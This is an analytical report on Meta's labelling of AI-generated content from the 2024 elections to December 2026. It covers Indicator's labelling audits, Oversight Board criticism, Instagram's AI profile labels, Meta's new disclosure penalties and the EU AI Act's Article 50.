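On 3 December 2024, Meta published *What We Saw on Our Platforms During 2024's Global Elections* (Clegg, 2024), which reported that AI had not caused the widespread deception people feared and that any impact was "modest and limited in scope". During the major elections it listed, including those in the United States, India, the European Union and Brazil, ratings of AI content on elections, politics and social topics made up less than 1% of all fact-checked misinformation. In the month before the US vote, Meta also rejected 590,000 requests to its image generator for pictures of five leading American politicians.

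The 1% figure is reassuring about the content that fact-checkers rated. It excludes fakes that never reached them or that they failed to recognise as AI, and it measures ratings, not how many people saw each item. It is also almost no evidence of the labels' effect, since there may have been few AI fakes for reasons unrelated to labelling. Clegg named the Munich accord among Meta's efforts but did not mention "AI info". At a press briefing covered in Reuters' *Meta says gen AI had muted impact on global elections this year* (2024), he said Meta had been able to quickly label or remove the small amount of AI misinformation it found. He gave no figures there for how often Meta had used a label, and he did not say which label it had used.

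The October count covers most of the last five weeks of the US campaign, but it cannot fill this gap because Meta did not report how many of the labelled items were about politics or how many were deceptive.

Outsiders had little to check these accounts against because the accord had set no benchmarks. Senator Warner criticised the signatories in August for being vague about enforcement, before the September change and the US vote. A later audit by the publication Indicator found that platforms correctly labelled just over 30% of AI-made test posts, but it covered labelling in general rather than the 2024 campaigns.

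The accord covered AI alterations of a candidate's appearance or actions as well as complete fabrications. Less than eight weeks before the US election, Meta announced that it would move the label into the post's menu for content its signals identified as only edited with AI. This did not clearly break the accord, which asked platforms only to work towards providing context, and a menu entry arguably provides some. But a voter who saw an AI-edited photograph of a candidate would now have to open the menu to find the label, unless Meta's staff or a fact-checker had intervened.

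## Tests, errors and stricter rules from 2025 to December 2026

When Meta stopped removing manipulated videos in 2024, it planned to rely on labels and outside fact-checkers. In January 2025 it announced the end of its fact-checking programme in the United States, which left it more reliant on labels there. According to Loyola University Chicago, successive versions of Meta's misinformation policy had already gradually dropped explicit mentions of removing AI-generated misinformation and promoted labelling instead.

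Meta's figures were little help in judging whether the labels could do this job, because its October 2024 count left out AI-made posts that had no label. Outsiders could measure missed labels only by posting content they knew was AI-made and checking whether the platform labeled it.

### Indicator's two audits

Indicator ran such a test in October 2025. Over three weeks it published 516 posts with AI-made images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, or 33%. Pinterest did best, at 55%. TikTok labelled videos from its own in-app generator but no other AI videos. Google and Meta regularly failed to label content from their own generators, which should have been the easiest to recognise. Meta, Pinterest and TikTok declined to comment on the record. They did not dispute the findings and described labelling as a work in progress.

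The second audit followed in March 2026. An Indicator reporter made more than 200 images and videos with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI and posted them on the same five platforms. LinkedIn and Pinterest each labelled 67%, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram had the lowest rate, labelling 15 of 105 images (14%), and was the only platform that had not improved since October. Its rate in the first audit must therefore have been at least 14%, though below Pinterest's 55%.

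### Where the labels went missing

Automatic labeling requires the generator to attach a signal to the file, the signal to survive until upload, and the platform to read the signal and show a label. The second audit suggests failures at more than one of these steps.

Indicator found that images and videos from meta.ai, the website of Meta's AI assistant, did not appear to have Content Credentials, although Meta sits on the steering committee of C2PA. The images may still have carried other signals. In 2024 Clegg had said that images from Meta's generator carried an invisible watermark, and IPTC had noted that they also carried IPTC's metadata value. If those marks were still in use, Instagram had failed to act on signals that Meta itself had created.

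Other signals may have been lost between the generator and the post. The reporter found that the result depended partly on the device used for the upload, perhaps because a phone or an app strips metadata that a desktop browser leaves alone. Or Instagram might check uploads from phones and computers differently, in which case the signal was still there and Instagram was at fault.

The gap between platforms suggests that labelling fails in the last steps, when a platform reads the signal and shows the label. If the reporter posted a similar mix of files everywhere, LinkedIn and Pinterest correctly labelled about half of the files where Instagram did not. Instagram may still have detected some of the files it failed to label. Andy Parsons of Adobe told Indicator during the first audit that many platforms read C2PA data but sometimes use it only internally.

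Brendan Quinn, IPTC's managing director, told Indicator that platforms "have the talent to implement C2PA tomorrow" and lack only the will. His argument is persuasive for images made with Meta's own AI tools, because Meta runs both the generator and the platform. It is less persuasive for images from another company's tool that have lost their metadata while passing through several apps. Claire Leibowicz of Partnership on AI had allowed for real obstacles in her comments to Indicator on the first audit. She wanted companies to specify them so that others could help, and not to use complexity "as a shield for inaction".

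The 105 images were not a random sample of the AI images on Instagram, because the reporter chose the tools. If they had been, the true labelling rate would probably lie between about 9% and 22%, which is poor even at the upper end. According to Indicator, the failures were not random either. Files from the same tool, uploaded in the same way, may succeed or fail together, so a different mix could have given a noticeably different rate. The mix also somewhat favoured the platforms, since all the generators belonged to large companies involved in the labelling effort, while someone who wants to deceive people can pick a tool that adds no signal.

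The audits didn't measure how often Meta puts AI labels on posts that aren't AI-made, because every test post was AI-made. They also don't contradict Meta's figures from 2024, since Instagram could label hundreds of millions of items in a month and still miss most AI images.

### The Oversight Board's criticism

The Oversight Board addressed the same problem in March 2026. Its recommendations followed an examination of deceptive material from the 2025 conflict between Israel and Iran, according to Hypebeast's *Instagram Is Testing Voluntary "AI Creator" Labels*. The Board was concerned that Meta applied C2PA unevenly and properly labelled only some of the output of its own generators, according to a news report carried by techyes. The Board was citing reports by others, so its statement does not independently confirm what Indicator found.

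The Board asked Meta to build better detection tools and to apply the high-risk label more often. It had already criticised Meta's uneven use of that label in the Iraqi Kurdistan case of June 2025. Meta's staff use their own judgement to decide when to apply the label, so better metadata alone would not lead them to apply it more often. Human review is also slow in a war, when fakes can spread within hours.

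According to techyes, the Board also wanted information from Content Credentials to be "clearly visible and accessible to users". Meta had made its label for AI-edited content less visible in September 2024 by moving it into a menu.

Another request was that Meta explain its penalties for breaking the AI rules. Penalties matter most for self-disclosure, because users who expect none have little reason to declare a convincing fake. At the time, Meta warned on a help page only that there "may be penalties" for sharing content without a required label. Meta's next changes made at least one penalty explicit.

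### Labels for people who do not exist

In May 2026 Instagram began testing an "AI creator" label for whole accounts, which appeared on the profile and on the account's posts and reels. Hypebeast considered it more upfront than the vague "AI info". But the label was optional, and MediaPost's *Instagram Limits Reach For Creator Profiles Without 'AI-Generated' Label* (2026) reports that it had no effect on recommendations. An account that passed off an invented person as real therefore had no reason to use it.

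On 31 August, Instagram renamed the "AI creator" label "AI-generated profile" and said it would limit the reach of accounts that feature AI-generated people but don't carry the label, according to TechRepublic's *Instagram Cracks Down on AI Influencers That Pretend to Be Real* (2026). The new name removed an ambiguity, because "AI creator" could equally describe a human artist who works with AI.

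According to Outlook Business' *Instagram's New AI Rule*, Instagram notifies an account when it detects an AI-generated person and the profile has no AI label. The owner can then add the label or appeal, and either can restore the account's eligibility for recommendations. The profile label appears beside any post that has no AI label of its own. Creators do not need the label merely because they used AI somewhere in their work.

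This rule depends on whether the AI content would lead a viewer to believe that a real person runs the account or appears in it. It is closer to Partnership on AI's idea of a "material" use than Meta's 2024 distinction between generated and edited files was. Such content is hard to detect because a file's metadata can show that AI made an image, but not whether the person in it exists.

### "AI content" on real photographs

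By this time the label on individual posts read "AI content" instead of "AI info", and it was again appearing on real photographs. gen-ai.news' *Instagram’s AI detection is a mess (again)* (2026) describes several weeks of errors up to 4 September. Users reported the label on photographs after minor edits with the background remover in the design program Canva, while AI-generated pictures went unlabelled. Qué!'s *Etiquetas de IA en Instagram* (2026), a Spanish news report from the same day, describes both errors. These complaints show that the errors occurred, but not how common they were.

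gen-ai.news suggests that Meta's system may be reacting to metadata or traces of processing in the file rather than recognising AI-generated content. This explanation is likely, and familiar from earlier cases. Removing a background does not have to add generated pixels, and the site calls it a long-standing, non-generative technique. But many current tools use machine learning to find the outline of the subject, and Canva may have recorded this as a use of AI. As with Eric Paré's light paintings in 2024, only the metadata of the affected files could show who was at fault.

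Under the rule Meta had announced in September 2024, it should have disclosed a detected edit only in the post's menu. If users saw "AI content" on the post itself, Meta had either mistaken an edited photograph for a generated one or stopped following that rule.

The new wording made such errors worse. On a real photograph with its background removed, "AI content" is misleading in much the same way as "Made with AI" was, although it is clearer than "AI info" on a picture generated from a prompt.

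### The rules of 2 December 2026

On 2 December Meta extended its disclosure requirement to realistic images and set a specific penalty for failing to comply. EconoTimes' *Meta Cuts Recommendation Reach for Unlabeled Realistic AI Content* (2026) reports that the change took effect immediately on Instagram and Facebook. The table compares the change with the general rules on Meta's earlier help page.

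| | Before 2 December 2026 | From 2 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Realistic AI video and audio | Users had to disclose | Users have to disclose |
| Realistic AI images | No duty to disclose, but Meta could add a label | Users have to disclose |
| Penalty for an undisclosed post | Possible, but not specified | Loss of eligibility for recommendations |

Recommendations are posts that a platform shows to people who do not follow the account, so a creator who loses them can lose most of their new viewers. The post itself stays up. When Meta detects undisclosed AI use in a post, it tells the creator that it has limited the post's reach. The creator can then disclose the AI use or ask for a review. Hutchinson (2026) reports in *Facebook expands AI disclosures* that creators who repeatedly fail to disclose face restrictions on their whole profile or Page. Facebook also renamed its own "AI creator"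 label "AI-generated Page" and will limit the reach of Pages that regularly show an AI-generated person without the label.

Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Meta Signals Major Shift Against the Unlabeled AI-Generated Content*, describes two exemptions. Users need not label obviously unreal content, such as the animated dramas about quarrelling fruit that were popular at the time, or images with only minimal edits. The second exemption should protect photographers such as Matt Suess, but it is hard to apply automatically if a file's metadata does not record the size of an edit.

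Hutchinson (2026), in *Instagram expands enforcement of AI content labeling*, expects that wider enforcement could lead Meta to treat more real content as AI-made. Instagram conceded that its systems "may not always get this right". Such an error now does more harm than it did in 2024, when a wrong label embarrassed photographers but did not reduce their reach. A photographer whose real picture Meta has flagged can wait for a review or falsely declare that AI made it. If the declaration restores the picture's reach sooner, some people will choose it, and the labels will become less accurate.

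The penalty gives people who use AI openly more reason to disclose it, since they keep their recommendations if they add the label and risk losing them if they do not. Someone spreading a fake has to weigh the chance of detection. If Meta detected only as many AI images as Instagram labelled in Indicator's second audit, about six in seven would go undetected. The real share could be lower, since Meta may detect images it does not label and may have improved its systems since March. Removing the metadata from a fake still helps its maker, who now avoids both the label and the loss of reach.

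Harrison Dupré doubts that Meta will enforce the rules effectively. She points to realistic AI content already common on its platforms, including fake veterans and faith healers. She also cites Meta employees who told *The Guardian* that the company's move to automated moderation was a "mess". Meta disputed that description and said its AI had been helpful. The new rules took effect on 2 December, and no results were known by 5 December.

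### Did the law require the new rules?

Meta announced its rules on 2 December 2026, and the date suggests a legal motive. The transparency duties for AI-generated content in Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act began to apply on 2 August 2026. AI systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply, according to the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*.

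Meta had also agreed to sign the voluntary code that accompanies Article 50. PPC Land notes that Meta's public statement came five days before the article became binding. That statement, *Meta is Signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency* (Reinisch, 2026), presented the decision as a continuation of the February 2024 labelling plan and warned that a "growing array of different labels and disclosures" could overwhelm people. It announced no new duties for users.

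In its December announcement, Instagram gave a different reason, saying that people who see realistic content "want to know whether it was made with AI", as quoted by Hutchinson. Neither he nor Harrison Dupré reports that Meta linked the rules to the code or to any law.

The legal duties do not match Meta's rules closely either. According to the European Commission, companies that supply generative AI systems (providers) must mark what those systems produce, and those who use the systems (deployers) must label deepfakes and certain texts on matters of public interest. The code adds no further obligations. An advertising agency that posts a deepfake might therefore need to label it, and could do so with Meta's disclosure tool. But Article 50 does not appear to require a platform to reduce the reach of other people's unlabelled posts.

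Meta may also have faced pressure from outside Europe. When Indicator published its second audit, rules on AI labels had been approved or were about to take effect in California, India, South Korea and Vietnam. Meta may have wanted one policy to suit several of these places, though there is no direct evidence of this. David Evan Harris, who helped write California's AI Transparency Act, thought the audit confirmed that the companies' voluntary commitments "cannot be taken seriously".

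Article 50 affects Meta's own generators more directly, and Indicator had found that Content Credentials were apparently missing from their output. As a provider, Meta has to mark that output so that software can read the marking. It doesn't have to use Content Credentials, since the code calls for marking that is "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, as far as technically feasible". An invisible watermark might meet part of that description, but if only Meta could read it, other platforms still couldn't recognise Meta's images.
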